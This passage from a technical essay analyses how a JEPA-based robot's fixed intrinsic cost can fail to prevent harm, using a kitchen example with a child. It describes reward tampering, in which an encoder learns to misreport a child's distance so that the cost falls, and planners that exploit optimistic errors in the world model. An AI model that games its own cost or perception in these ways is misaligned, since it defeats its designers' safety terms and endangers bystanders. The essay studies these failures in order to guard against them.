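Each of these choices restricts what a cost term can measure. In the wax experiment described earlier, the robot reliably protected the pan under the same definition of "too hot" only when it also had an infrared camera. Freezing a cost term for heat is therefore not enough if the robot has only an ordinary camera.

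### The right term with the wrong state

In the kitchen example, the closeness term added 6 to the cost of plan A, which passes the child, and the robot chose plan B. Suppose the training data contained few small children, so the state encodes this child poorly and the same term returns 3.

| Term | Plan A, child encoded well | Plan A, child encoded poorly | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2 | 2 | 4 |
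| Closeness to a person | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| "Pan on the table soon" | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total, with all weights at 1 | 9 | 6 | 7 |

Plan A now wins with a cost of 6 against 7, and the robot carries the hot pan past the child. Plan A would win with any reading below 4, so the term has to lose only a little over a third of its value. An inspector who compared the term's code with the original would find no difference. Plan C, which put the pan on the near corner of the table, had the opposite problem, because the forecast was right but the cost lacked a term for the harm.

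### Detail that a JEPA leaves out

A JEPA is designed to leave out some details of its input, which LeCun regards as a considerable advantage over models that predict pixels. He expects his first two criteria to keep the loss of information small, but they measure the amount of information and not its importance. The flicker of a curtain and a toddler's next movement are both hard to predict, and prediction error alone does not train the encoder to keep information about the toddler and discard information about the curtain.

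H-JEPA, LeCun's layered version, loses more detail in its upper layers, which predict further ahead from coarser descriptions. In his example of a drive across town, the upper layer keeps the approximate route and likely arrival time but omits the details of trajectories, other cars and traffic signals. A cost term for closeness to a cyclist could not be computed from that layer. It would have to apply to the lower layers, which predict only the next few seconds.

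LeCun describes a remedy, though he doesn't present it as a safety measure. Designers can attach prediction heads, small networks that learn to predict chosen variables, such as the distance to the nearest person, from the predicted state. The heads' prediction errors also help train the rest of the model, which pushes it to retain those variables. This works only for variables that are easy to derive from the data and that designers already know are relevant. Designers would have to anticipate each hazard both when they write the cost and when they train perception.

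Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, measured how easily a JEPA can lose essential information. They trained and tested models on images with two coloured rectangles added, which slid along the edge at constant speed. The rectangles never covered the task, so an ideal model would have been unaffected. LeWorldModel's success on Push-T was 1%, compared with the 96% that its developers had reported on clean images. On Reacher it fell from 86% to 7%. When the team trained a decoder to turn LeWorldModel's Reacher states back into pictures, the robot's own arm was missing. SIGReg had not prevented this. The encoder may have represented the rectangles instead, since they vary from one recording to the next and are simple to predict.

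Their own model splits the state into two parts. The first has 128 numbers and must contain enough information to reveal which action the robot has just taken. The second has 64 numbers, and training penalises it for containing that information. Only the first part enters the cost that the planner minimises. With the rectangles present, this model succeeded 87% of the time on Push-T and 48% on Reacher. On clean images, its success rate was lower than LeWorldModel's by 18 percentage points on Push-T and 25 on Reacher.

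The split is a good way to ignore moving rectangles, but it treats a child much the same way. Because the robot's actions don't directly control the child, training would tend to put the child in the part of the state that the planner never uses. Byrd and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the uncontrollable part of a scene never affects the controllable part, and that handling a person working beside the robot would require an extension. A closeness term would need both parts, because the distance between the robot and the child depends on where each one goes. The child may also move in response to the robot, which the model rules out.

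The predictor must work well too, because the cost scores predicted states. In *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026) tested LeWorldModel on goals further away than usual. On Push-T, its success rate fell from 88.0% for goals 25 steps away to 18.8% for goals 75 steps away. In many of the failures, the encoder had represented the goal correctly, but the predictor's behaviour was not directed towards it. The researchers detected this from how strongly each network's output responded to small changes in its input. The predictor may not always cause such a drop, however. In an experiment described in the previous section, a similar decline almost disappeared when researchers kept the world model and changed only the cost.

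Their detector can work before the robot moves. On the distant Push-T goals, it flagged 29% of attempts, and all of those failed when the planner went ahead. When the researchers substituted a closer goal, 26.4% succeeded. The detector raised no false alarms on ordinary Push-T goals. A kitchen robot could use a similar check to stop and wait when its predictions are unreliable, but the evidence so far comes from one model on two simulated tasks.

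### When a JEPA recovers the true state

These experiments show that a JEPA can encode the physical facts or lose them. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) worked out conditions under which it must encode them. They imagine a world with a fixed number of hidden quantities, such as positions and velocities, and call the list of their values r. The encoder sees only images, which depend on r in some complicated way.

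The proof assumes that the hidden quantities are independent of one another and each follow a bell curve, and that each changes over time by shrinking slightly towards its average and picking up random noise. If ρ is the correlation between a quantity's value now and its value in the next view, then:

r[next] = ρ · r + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

LeJEPA pulls the representations of successive views together while keeping the cloud of representations Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the best it can do is

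s = Q · r

where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The encoder has undone the complicated rendering of the world into images, and a weighted sum of the state's components recovers each hidden quantity exactly.

The reason is that distortions make a representation less stable over time. If ρ is 0.9, a component that varies linearly with a hidden quantity has a correlation of 0.9 between one view and the next. The correlation is 0.9² = 0.81 for a purely quadratic component and about 0.73 for a purely cubic one. Any curvature therefore makes successive representations less alike and raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that within the broader class of worlds they consider, the guarantee holds only if the hidden quantities are Gaussian.

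Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so they bound the error:

average of ‖s − Q·r‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is how far the loss is above its minimum, and ε is how far the cloud is from having equal, uncorrelated spread in all directions. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.1, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.14. The bound limits only the total error across all the hidden quantities, so most of the error could be in the child's position.

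A kitchen also violates the proof's assumptions. Whether a child is in the room is a yes-or-no fact, so it doesn't follow a bell curve. Children move in response to robots, pans and parents, so the quantities are not independent. Klindt and colleagues report experiments that go beyond their assumptions, including some on natural images, but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

Their last theorem shows that if the encoder has recovered the world up to a rotation, planning with the learned state gives the same actions and the same cost as planning with the true one, provided that rotating the state leaves the cost unchanged. The distance between a predicted state and a goal state meets this condition, because a rotation moves both together. A closeness term generally doesn't, because it depends on particular quantities and a rotation mixes them with others. The guarantee therefore suits costs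 that represent a goal better than costs that represent a specific danger. A designer can still write a closeness term, but needs labelled examples to find which combination of numbers in the learned state encodes the distance.

### When the encoder keeps learning

In a comment below his critique, Byrnes asked how the intrinsic cost could be immutable if the state it depends on keeps changing through self-supervised learning. The rotation in the theorem illustrates the problem. Suppose the state has two numbers, the child's distance and the height of the pan, and the closeness term uses the first. A second training run could satisfy LeJEPA's objective equally well with an encoder that puts the height first and the negative of the distance second. The unchanged closeness term would then respond to the height of the pan.

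Separate training runs can differ this much. An encoder that keeps learning while the agent operates would probably shift more slowly, but nothing in the loss keeps its axes fixed. LeCun's design allows such learning, since the agent can compare each prediction with what happens next and adjust its world model.

Engineers could freeze the encoder along with the cost term and still let the predictor learn. Maes and colleagues hold LeWorldModel's parameters fixed during planning, so the state keeps its meaning within one deployment. But an agent with a frozen encoder can't learn to perceive anything new, and LeCun wants an agent that seeks out unfamiliar situations and improves its model there. Freezing would also preserve any blind spots the encoder had at deployment, such as barely registering small children.

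Alternatively, the encoder could keep learning, and engineers could retrain the term after each update. They would keep a fixed set of images labelled "too close" or "safe", run them through the new encoder, and fit the term to the new states. Even with fixed labels, retraining the term would contradict LeCun's statement that the intrinsic cost is closed to learning. Somebody would also have to check each new fit before the robot went back to work.

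As a compromise, designers could keep the formula max(0, 1 − d) fixed, fit the robot with a rangefinder, and train a prediction head to predict the rangefinder's reading d from the state. Whenever the encoder changed, the head would be corrected using new readings, while the formula and the unit of measurement stayed the same. This works for distance because an instrument can measure it, but no such instrument exists for pain or distress, so people would have to provide the labels.

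### Could the cost train perception?

The encoder failures described so far come from poor data, poor sensors or a training loss that takes no account of the cost. The encoder could also fail by learning to produce states that the cost scores as comfortable, whether or not they are accurate. LeCun writes that gradients of the energy can flow back through the world model, the actor and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning".

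Planning with the cost's gradient doesn't harm the encoder, because the agent holds every parameter fixed and uses the gradient to adjust its actions. In learning, a gradient adjusts the parameters, and a gradient from the cost adjusts them in whatever direction lowers the cost. Suppose that perception estimates the child's distance as m times a signal from the camera, that m is 1, and that the child is 0.4 metres away. The closeness cost is 1 − 0.4m, or 0.6. Raising m lowers the cost, so training could continue until m reached 2.5, when the estimated distance would be 1 metre and the cost zero, although the child had not moved.

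Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of failure reward tampering. An agent tampers with its reward if it improves its score by interfering with the process that produces the score, without doing the task any better. It can interfere with the formula for the score or with the formula's input. An immutable cost protects the formula but not the input, just as locking a thermostat doesn't stop anyone from holding a cup of hot tea against its sensor.

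Collapse shows that encoders do take such shortcuts when a loss allows them. The only difference is that collapse makes a JEPA's prediction error small, whereas tampering would make its discomfort small. If SIGReg worked perfectly, it would fix the overall distribution of states, and therefore the average of any fixed cost term over the training data. The encoder could then only move discomfort from some situations to others, but it could still represent a burn as a comfortable state.

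Engineers can avoid the direct form of this problem by not training these modules on the cost. LeCun's account of training the world model relies on prediction, and LeWorldModel learned without any rewards. Engineers can also let the cost's gradient pass through the encoder to the actions while blocking it from changing the encoder's parameters. A prediction head does send a training signal into the encoder, but its loss falls as it predicts a measured quantity more accurately, so a falsely comfortable reading would raise that loss. However, keeping the cost out of training is a separate design choice, and making the cost immutable does not enforce it.

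The cost can also influence perception through the data, because it determines the agent's actions. LeCun notes that the quality of a world model depends greatly on the variety of situations it observes, which in turn depends on those actions. A robot with a strong closeness term will keep away from people, so if it learns from its own experience, it will record few close encounters. Its encoder and predictor would then have the least training in the situations where the closeness term most depends on an accurate state. A curiosity term would have the opposite effect, by sending the robot to look at children up close.

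## The trainable critic and the short-term memory: the learned half of the objective

Training sets all of the critic's parameters but never changes the intrinsic cost, the other half of the objective. The critic learns from records in the agent's short-term memory, so the costs it assigns depend on which records the memory keeps.

### Keys, values and blends

LeCun explains the memory with a bottle that someone moves from the kitchen to the dining room. Only the bottle and the two rooms change, so recomputing the state of the whole house would be wasteful. He proposes a writable store with an entry for each thing, made up of a key that identifies the thing and a value that describes its current condition. Such a store can also hold past states and their costs.

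A module reads the memory by sending it a query, which is another list of numbers. The memory scores the query against every key, turns the scores into weights and returns a blend of the values:

c[j] = exp(m[j]) / (γ + exp(m[1]) + exp(m[2]) + …)

Mem(q) = c[1]·v[1] + c[2]·v[2] + …

Here m[j] is the score for entry j, v[j] is its value and γ is a positive constant. LeCun describes the score as a measure of dissimilarity, but the formula gives higher scores more weight, so it works only if the score measures similarity. To write a new value r, the memory moves each old value towards r in proportion to its weight:

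new v[j] = c[j]·r + (1 − c[j])·v[j]

If no key is close to the query, the memory can open a new entry instead.

Suppose the kitchen robot stores past costs this way. One entry records an uneventful walk past an adult, with a cost of 0, and another records a near-collision with a child, with a cost of 5. The robot now passes an older child. If exp(m) is 6 for the first entry and 3 for the second, and γ is 1, the weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and the memory returns a cost of 1.5. The pass goes well, so the robot writes a cost of 0 with the same weights. The cost stored for the near-collision drops from 5 to 3.5, and after five such passes it is 0.84.

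The constant γ also has the side effect of lowering the cost computed for unfamiliar situations. If a situation resembles neither entry, so that exp(m) is 0.1 for both, the original two costs blend to about 0.4. An unfamiliar situation would then get almost as low a cost as a safe one, unless the memory also output a signal that no entry matched well.

Separate entries for separate moments would prevent the erosion, and LeCun's account of critic training suggests that the memory has them, since it stores states by time. But he doesn't say how many entries the memory holds or which ones it drops when it is full. He calls its precise architecture and function "somewhat fuzzy" and warns that such a memory may be difficult to get working for complex planning. Roynard (2026), in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents*, also objects that it has no policy for forgetting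 or consolidating what it stores. Roynard's other objection, that the memory has no index by time, seems inconsistent with LeCun's description. The forgetting policy matters a good deal for safety because the critic can't learn from an accident that the memory has dropped.

### One training step

As the agent plans, the intrinsic cost module writes triplets into the memory, each consisting of a time, the state at that time and the state's intrinsic energy:

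(τ, s[τ], IC(s[τ]))

To train, the critic retrieves a state from time τ and the energy recorded δ steps later. Training then adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between that later energy and the critic's output for the earlier state:

L = (IC(s[τ+δ]) − TC(s[τ]))²

Suppose a critic has a single parameter w and returns w·x, where x is 1 if a child is walking towards the robot and 0 otherwise. At time 10, a child two metres away starts walking towards the robot, and the intrinsic energy is 0. At time 12, the child is 20 centimetres away and the closeness term returns 0.8. If w is 0.2, the critic's output for time 10 is 0.2, which is 0.6 too low, so the loss (the squared error) is 0.36. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −2 × 0.6 × 1 = −1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises by 0.12 to 0.32, and the loss on this pair falls to 0.23. After many such pairs,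 the critic predicts the later cost as soon as the child starts walking, while the intrinsic cost is still 0.

LeCun calls this the simplest scenario. The critic could instead predict a discounted sum of future energies, in which later ones count for less, or a distribution over possible energies. He compares the general approach to A2C, a reinforcement-learning method that trains a critic alongside a policy.

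LeCun has the agent store both states it perceived and states the world model predicted during planning. The robot can therefore learn that a route leads to a burn without burning anybody. But if the world model wrongly predicts that a route is safe, the memory stores a false state with a correctly computed low cost, and the critic learns from it. The triplet has no field to show whether the state was perceived or predicted, though engineers could easily add one.

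World models do make errors of this kind. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network to improve plans inside a frozen LeWorldModel. In a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a cube, the model sometimes predicted that a grasp that missed the cube would still pick it up, and the planner exploited the error. Retraining the world model and the planner on collected episodes, including these failures, raised the success rate from 92.7% to 95.0%, but they say retraining reduces the problem without eliminating it. Their critic learned from recorded episodes, so the falsely predicted grasps affected only the planner. In LeCun's design, the same grasps could enter the critic's training data as successes.

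### Long-term costs and subgoals

LeCun (2022), in slides for a talk nearly three months before the June paper, equated the trainable critic with the critic of reinforcement learning and also used it to implement subgoals. Both roles remain in the paper.

The critic's first job is to estimate costs beyond the end of the plan. Simulating the world takes a lot of computation, so plans are short, and a robot that plans ten seconds ahead will never predict a flat battery an hour from now. The critic can learn from the memory that a low charge tends to come before high discomfort, and can add that expected discomfort to the cost of a plan that wastes power. A discount makes distant costs count for less. At 0.95 per step, a cost of 6 fifty steps ahead adds less than 0.5 to the current estimate.

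LeCun's planner can also count the same event more than once, because it adds up the whole cost, including the critic's forecast, at every step of the plan. If a burn occurs at step 3, the intrinsic cost counts it there, and the critic may already have counted it at steps 1 and 2. Engineers can avoid this by applying the critic only to the last predicted state, as Sommer and Schilling do.

The critic's second role is to represent a subgoal, such as "pan on the table soon". The training step above teaches the critic to forecast discomfort, so it can teach a subgoal only if the intrinsic cost already depends on finishing the task. LeCun mentions "fulfilling a particular program" as a possible drive. With such a drive, discomfort would fall when the pan reached the table, and the critic could learn to predict the drop.

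Otherwise the subgoal needs its own learned term. LeCun suggests training a transformer to measure how far the world is from a desired condition, such as a nut sitting on a screw, with extra inputs specifying which condition to check. He doesn't say what data it would learn from. The training signal would presumably come from labelled examples or demonstrations, not from the intrinsic cost.

In H-JEPA, LeCun's layered design, the agent generates subgoals as it plans. The upper layer chooses abstract actions, which become conditions for the layer below to meet. For the robot, one condition might be "at the far end of the counter in two seconds". A cost module compares each condition with the lower layer's predicted state, and the lower layer searches for movements that reduce the difference. LeCun describes this search as minimising the subgoal costs and doesn't mention intrinsic terms. Designers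 would have to include the closeness term in this search too, because the upper layer's description may be too coarse to show where the child is.

### Objectives inferred from experts

The critic can also incorporate objectives that the agent infers from watching experts, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This is the last of LeCun's four ways to specify behaviour.

It is difficult to infer an objective from behaviour because several objectives can explain the same behaviour. Suppose the robot watches a cook who always carries pans round the far side of the kitchen because a child plays near the stove. "Keep away from the child" explains every trip, but so does "use the far side". Both objectives produce the same route until the child moves to the far side, when a robot following the second would head straight towards the child. Recordings in which the child plays in different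 places would distinguish the two objectives, but somebody would have to realise that such recordings were needed.

Dawid and LeCun write that changes in the critic model the influence of culture, norms and other people. This puts much of what people would call the agent's values in the learned half of the objective, which could make the agent safer. In the earlier example, plan C put the hot pan within the child's reach because nobody had written a term against it. A robot that had watched careful cooks might have learned to avoid this. But a norm in the critic lacks the protection that LeCun gives the intrinsic cost, since later training can weaken or replace it.

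### When the critic outweighs a fixed term

The agent acts on the sum of the two halves of the objective. Suppose the critic has learned mostly from quick trips and overestimates the delay on the long route, so it rates plan B's subgoal term at 6 instead of 3.

| Term | Plan A (short) | Plan B, accurate critic | Plan B, critic too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Closeness to a person | 6 | 0 | 0 |
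| "Pan on the table soon" | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Total, with all weights at 1 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

Plan A now has the lower total, 9 against 10, so the robot carries the hot pan past the child. The closeness term still works as intended. Its formula is unchanged, perception has located the child correctly, and it adds 6 to plan A and nothing to plan B. An error of just over 2 points in the critic is enough to reverse the choice.

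LeCun's paper does not limit the size of the critic's output relative to the intrinsic cost. Energies can be negative, so a critic that returned −20 for a pan on the table could outweigh a very large penalty. The paper's comparison with classical control, quoted earlier, describes the cost function as learned, and in this example the learned part determines what the robot does.

Designers could limit the critic's total for any plan to between 0 and 3 points, so that it could favour plan A by at most 3. Battery use favours plan A by another 2, so the closeness term's 6 points would still make plan B the better choice. The limit would have to apply after the configurator had set its weights. It would also prevent the critic from assigning more than 3 points to any future harm, so designers might prefer to limit only the subgoal terms.

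### Does the fixed target keep the critic in line?

LeCun's design partly answers this worry. The critic's main task is to predict the intrinsic cost, which training can't change. A perfect critic would therefore penalize the same outcomes as the intrinsic cost, but before they happened, and an imperfect one would improve as the memory filled with new outcomes. This is an advantage over a critic that learns from changing human ratings, and it works well for frequent, measurable outcomes such as battery use.

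The critic works much less well for rare harms. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 similar states, and a harm with an energy of 50 follows one of them while nothing follows the rest. The squared loss is smallest when the critic returns the average, 0.05. This is a fair estimate of the expected cost, but saving 0.1 points of battery power will outweigh it. If the memory contains only the uneventful cases, the critic learns to return 0. Predicting a distribution, as LeCun suggests, would represent the small chance of a large harm, but only if the memory contains at least one real or imagined example.

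Byrnes's objection that the planner will seek out the critic's errors applies again in new situations, because the stored energies provide no direct information about states unlike those in the memory.

The argument does not apply to subgoal terms or objectives inferred from experts when they are trained on a target other than the intrinsic cost. Even the forecasting part may have a target that changes as the critic learns. Many critics, including A2C's, learn from a target that adds the critic's own estimate for a later state to the costs observed so far. This lets them learn about distant outcomes from short records, but an error in one state's estimate can spread to the estimates for earlier states.

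### Learned costs in JEPA planners

Several groups have recently added learned costs to JEPA planners. These costs estimate progress towards a goal, usually as the number of steps remaining, and none is learned from a fixed intrinsic cost of the kind LeCun describes. This work tests whether a critic helps an agent reach a goal, but not whether it can predict harm.

The usual alternative is the straight-line distance to the goal state. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) shows that in LeWorldModel this distance follows the physical distance only near the goal. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction can't guarantee a useful distance. Suppose the agent is at (0, 0) in the learned state space, with one goal at (2, 0) and another at (0, 1). The second goal is closer. If the encoder multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and the predictor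 adjusts to match, predictions stay just as accurate, but the second goal is now five times as far away as the first. SIGReg discourages such stretching by favouring equal spread in all directions, but a straight-line distance still leaves out any detour the agent must make round a wall.

The table compares success rates with plain distance and with a learned cost.

| Source | Task | Plain distance | Learned cost |
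|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning Latent Goal Costs* | DotWall | 54% | 98% |
| *Learning Latent Goal Costs* | PointMaze | 82% | 96% |
| *Value-guided action planning* | Wall, small steps | 55% | 71% |
| *Value-guided action planning* | Wall, large steps | 89% | 96% |
| *Value-guided action planning* | Maze | 54% | 63% |
| Sommer and Schilling | Two-Room, 25 steps | 84% | 100% |
| Sommer and Schilling | Two-Room, 100 steps | 13% | 73% |
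| Sommer and Schilling | Reacher | 99% | 88% |

The first two rows come from *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), which froze the encoder and world model and trained a small adapter so that later moments of a route had a lower cost than earlier ones. Sommer and Schilling's figures are for LeWorldModel with a standard planner that samples many action sequences and refines the best.

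Learned costs helped most where a wall or maze made the straight-line distance misleading. On Reacher, where plain distance already worked almost perfectly, the critic made planning worse. It also did not help in Two-Room at 100 steps with a second world model, PLDM, where success fell from 52% to 49%. A critic can therefore replace a good cost with a worse one, so engineers have to check for this with each task and world model.

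Most of these costs score only where a plan ends. Plans A and B both end with the pan on the table, so such a cost scores them the same, whether or not the robot passed the child on the way. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) adds a learned cost for the whole predicted path. Its training examples of bad paths include some that reach the right end point by an altered route and some from attempts that failed when the agent carried them out. This is closer to what a safety critic would need, although the bad paths are failures to reach a goal, not injuries. *Time-to-Goal* (2026) is simpler. It keeps the model frozen and learns only a new distance, using recorded data without rewards.

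*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, which LeCun co-wrote, goes further and uses the value objective to train the encoder. In the most successful version, the team trained the encoder on this objective alone, then trained the predictor. The encoded states then reflect what matters for reaching goals, and the objective doesn't require them to include information about a bystander. The team acknowledges that the learned values are inaccurate, especially for states far from the goal, which are sparse in the training data.

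Their training loss also gives more weight to results that are better than the critic predicted than to results that are worse, so that the critic learns from imperfect recordings what a good sequence of actions could achieve. The team notes that this biases the method in random environments, where a good result may be due to luck. The effect could be large if engineers used such a loss to predict harm. Suppose that passing the child has a cost of 0 or 6 with equal probability, depending on whether the child steps forward. LeCun's squared loss would train the critic to predict the average, 3. A loss that weighted better-than-predicted results at 0.9 and worse ones at 0.1 would train it to predict 0.6.

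## The actor: planning against the cost, and acting without it

The cost affects the robot's behaviour only through the actor, which either acts by reflex (Mode-1) or plans (Mode-2). LeCun compares Mode-1 to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast, automatic "System 1" and Mode-2 to his slow, deliberate "System 2".

### The seven steps of a Mode-2 episode

LeCun divides the planning loop into seven steps. The agent perceives the world, proposes a sequence of actions, simulates the results, evaluates their cost, improves the sequence, carries out the first action or the first few, and stores the states and costs in memory. The cost module also scores the current state in the first step, but the actor's objective is to minimize only the summed costs of the predicted states.

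Designers choose the length of each time step, the number of steps and the search method, and these choices affect safety even when the cost terms are good. The total cost is a sum over time, so a danger adds more to it the longer it lasts. Suppose the closeness term returns 0.8 at every step the robot spends beside the child. Passing slowly, in three steps, adds 2.4 to the total, while rushing past in one step adds 0.8. Unless another term penalises speed, rushing past with the hot pan has the lower total cost. If the robot passes the child between two steps, the closeness term may add nothing.

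### Gradients and sampling

Suppose the robot only has to choose how far from the child to pass. If y is the distance in metres, the total cost might be

F(y) = 6 · max(0, 1 − y) + 2y

where the first part penalises closeness and the second penalises the longer route. Below one metre the gradient is −6 + 2 = −4, so the cost falls as y increases. With a step size of 0.1, a gradient search that starts at y = 0 moves to 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and then back to 1.0. The cost falls from 6 to 4.4, 2.8, 2.4 and finally 2, its lowest possible value.

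Gradient search takes only a few predictions, but a gradient gives only the slope at the current plan. If the best route passes on the child's other side, the search may never find it, because every small change in that direction raises the cost. Designers can reduce this problem by starting the search from many random plans.

The cross-entropy method needs no gradient. It samples many plans at random, scores them, keeps the best few, and samples again around their average with a narrower spread. If the first samples are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 and 2.0 metres, their costs are 5.6, 4.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 4.0. The best two are 0.9 and 1.4, so the next round samples around 1.15 metres. The method works with costs that change abruptly, such as at a battery threshold, but it requires far more predictions than a gradient-based method. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, count 45,000 predictions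 for one plan in a typical setting with 300 candidates, 30 rounds and five predicted steps for each candidate.

Replanning often can make an agent less successful, even though it should limit the damage from bad predictions. On Push-T, a block-pushing task, the cross-entropy planner of Bansal and colleagues succeeded 90% of the time when it carried out five blocks of actions before replanning, but only 34% when it replanned after every block. A likely reason, which they describe when discussing learned controllers, is that if the cost scores only the end of the plan, each new plan resets the deadline and the agent can keep putting off reaching the goal. LeCun's summed cost discourages this, provided it includes a term that penalizes every step spent away from the goal.

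### V-JEPA 2-AC on real robot arms

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of V-JEPA 2, plans with the cross-entropy method. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) defines the planner's cost as the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted state and the encoded picture of the goal. In the reported timing test, the planner looked one action ahead, scored 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, and took 16 seconds to choose an action. Each action could move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres.

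The researchers compared it with Octo, a policy that was trained to copy demonstrations and acts without planning. They ran each task 10 times in each of two laboratories that did not appear in the training data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
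| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Planning did better on every task that involved an object. However, the pick-and-place tasks also relied on people to supply two intermediate goal pictures and set when to switch between them. That schedule has 18 steps, so at 16 seconds per action, planning alone takes almost five minutes.

Slow planning would be a safety problem in a kitchen. A child walking at one metre per second can cover 16 metres while the robot chooses an action. Even a perfect closeness term would then score predictions based on an outdated picture. The researchers suggest several ways to speed up planning, including more computing power, fewer samples, gradient search, and a learned policy that supplies the starting plan.

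### Planning in layers

Longer plans are harder because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan. LeCun addresses this with H-JEPA, in which an upper layer's "actions" are conditions for the layer below to meet. He compares this to a servomechanism, a control device that receives a target position and moves towards it.

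The levels at which the agent evaluates the intrinsic cost affect its safety. In the single-layer diagram of Mode-2, every predicted state has a cost. In LeCun's two-layer diagram, the upper layer has a cost only on its final state, and the lower layer has costs only at steps 2 and 4, where it must meet the upper layer's conditions. A robot built exactly to this diagram could brush past the child at step 1 without penalty, as long as it was in the right place at step 2.

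In *H-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues built the layered version that LeCun co-presented in October 2026. The top layer minimises the distance between its final predicted state and the goal. Each lower layer tries to match the states predicted by the layer above, and the planning equations contain no other cost. When a four-legged robot had to cross a simulated maze, using three layers raised its success rate from 18% to 73%.

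The same work also shows that the upper layers lose some information about the scene. In a four-room environment, a second object moved independently of the agent and occasionally jumped to a random place. Its position became harder to recover at each higher layer, while the agent's position remained easy to recover. The researchers explain that the object's movement is predictable over a short period, but a longer period is more likely to include a jump. Similarly, a robot in a kitchen may be able to predict what a child will do in the next second but not in the next minute. The loss was small in the manipulation tasks, where the fastest and slowest parts of the scene changed at more similar speeds.

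An upper layer can also set bad subgoals. *CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) decoded the top layer's subgoals in the same maze, on tasks that the planner solved in some runs but not in others. In failed runs, 2.3% of the subgoals were inside walls, compared with 0.9% in successful runs. A subgoal could also lie where a child is standing. The lower layer would then either miss its subgoal or approach the child, depending on which cost was larger.

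The closeness term would therefore have to score every predicted state in the lowest layer, not only those with a condition to meet. A coarser version of the term in a higher layer could steer that layer's plan away from busy parts of the kitchen. LeCun also suggests optimising all the layers together instead of from the top down, which would let the upper layer change a subgoal that led to a high cost in the layers below.

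### Plans that look cheap because the model is wrong

A search compares predicted costs, so it favours plans whose cost the model underestimates, even if no single error is large. In the kitchen example with the child present, plan A really costs 9 and plan B costs 7. Suppose the model scores B correctly, but its scores for small variations of A contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score among 10 variations will be about 7.5 on average, so the robot will usually choose B. Among 100 variations, the lowest score will be about 6.5, and the robot will usually choose a version of A. The harm from A is the same in both cases, but the larger search is more likely to include a version whose cost the model underestimates by more than 2.

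A gradient search can move towards such errors directly. Liu and colleagues write the predicted cost as the true cost minus the model's optimism, ε:

C_pred(a) = C_true(a) − ε(a)

A change in the actions can lower the predicted cost by lowering the true cost or by raising ε, and the gradient doesn't separate the two. The team tested this with a frozen world model at 720 moments in the simulated maze, executing the plans the search had reached at different stages. The true error, the squared distance from the subgoal in the learned state space, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps of the search, then was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, so most of the later search lowered only the predicted error, and the gap between the two grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

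*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar problem in a layered version of LeWorldModel. The upper layer could search through abstract actions unlike any that real movements had produced in training. The paper proposes keeping the search close to abstract actions that the data supports. In a related approach, Bansal and colleagues train their controller with a penalty on actions more unusual than 95% of the recorded ones.

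Keeping plans close to the data leaves fewer model errors to exploit, but it can also exclude good plans. If the robot has rarely taken the long way round the kitchen, plan B may count as unusual. Making the intrinsic cost immutable doesn't help, because the cost still scores whatever state the model predicts.

### Mode-1: acting in one pass

Planning occupies the agent's only world model, so it can plan for just one complex task at a time. In Mode-1, a policy network A computes the action from the state in a single pass:

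a[0] = A(s[0])

Several policies can run at once, each specialised for different tasks. LeCun states that acting through these policies "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost".

The policy learns by copying Mode-2. After the agent plans, training adjusts the policy to reduce the difference between the policy's action and the one the planner chose. Researchers call this amortised inference because the agent does the search during training and reuses the result many times.

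In an empty kitchen, the closeness term is zero for both of the robot's plans. Plan A has a cost of 2 + 1 = 3 and plan B has a cost of 4 + 3 = 7, so the planner always chooses A and the policy learns to do the same.

| Situation | Cost of A | Cost of B | Planner chooses | Policy trained in an empty kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty kitchen | 3 | 7 | A | A |
| Child beside the short route | 9 | 7 | B | A |

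When the child is there, the robot carries the hot pan past the child because it doesn't compute either total. The cost module still scores the current state in Mode-1 and stores the result, so the closeness term registers the near miss and the critic can learn from it, but neither can prevent that action.

The fixed cost shapes a reflex only through past training. If the planner had practised with a child in the kitchen, the policy could have learned to choose B, provided the state represented the child well enough. Even then, training penalises the policy for differing from the planner's action, regardless of the harm this causes, so an error of 10 centimetres may count the same in an open room as beside a child's face.

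A correction to the cost also takes longer to affect a policy than a plan. If engineers add a term for leaving hot objects within reach, the planner uses it in its next plan, but an existing policy stays the same until somebody retrains it. The cost has even less influence on a policy that copies a human expert's actions, another of LeCun's ways to specify behaviour, because such a policy may never have learned from the intrinsic cost.

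Reflexes can also make a robot safer. A policy trained to stop when somebody comes close could react in milliseconds, long before a planner finished. Removing Mode-1 would give up this protection, so designers need a way to keep fast actions subject to the cost.

### Keeping the cost involved

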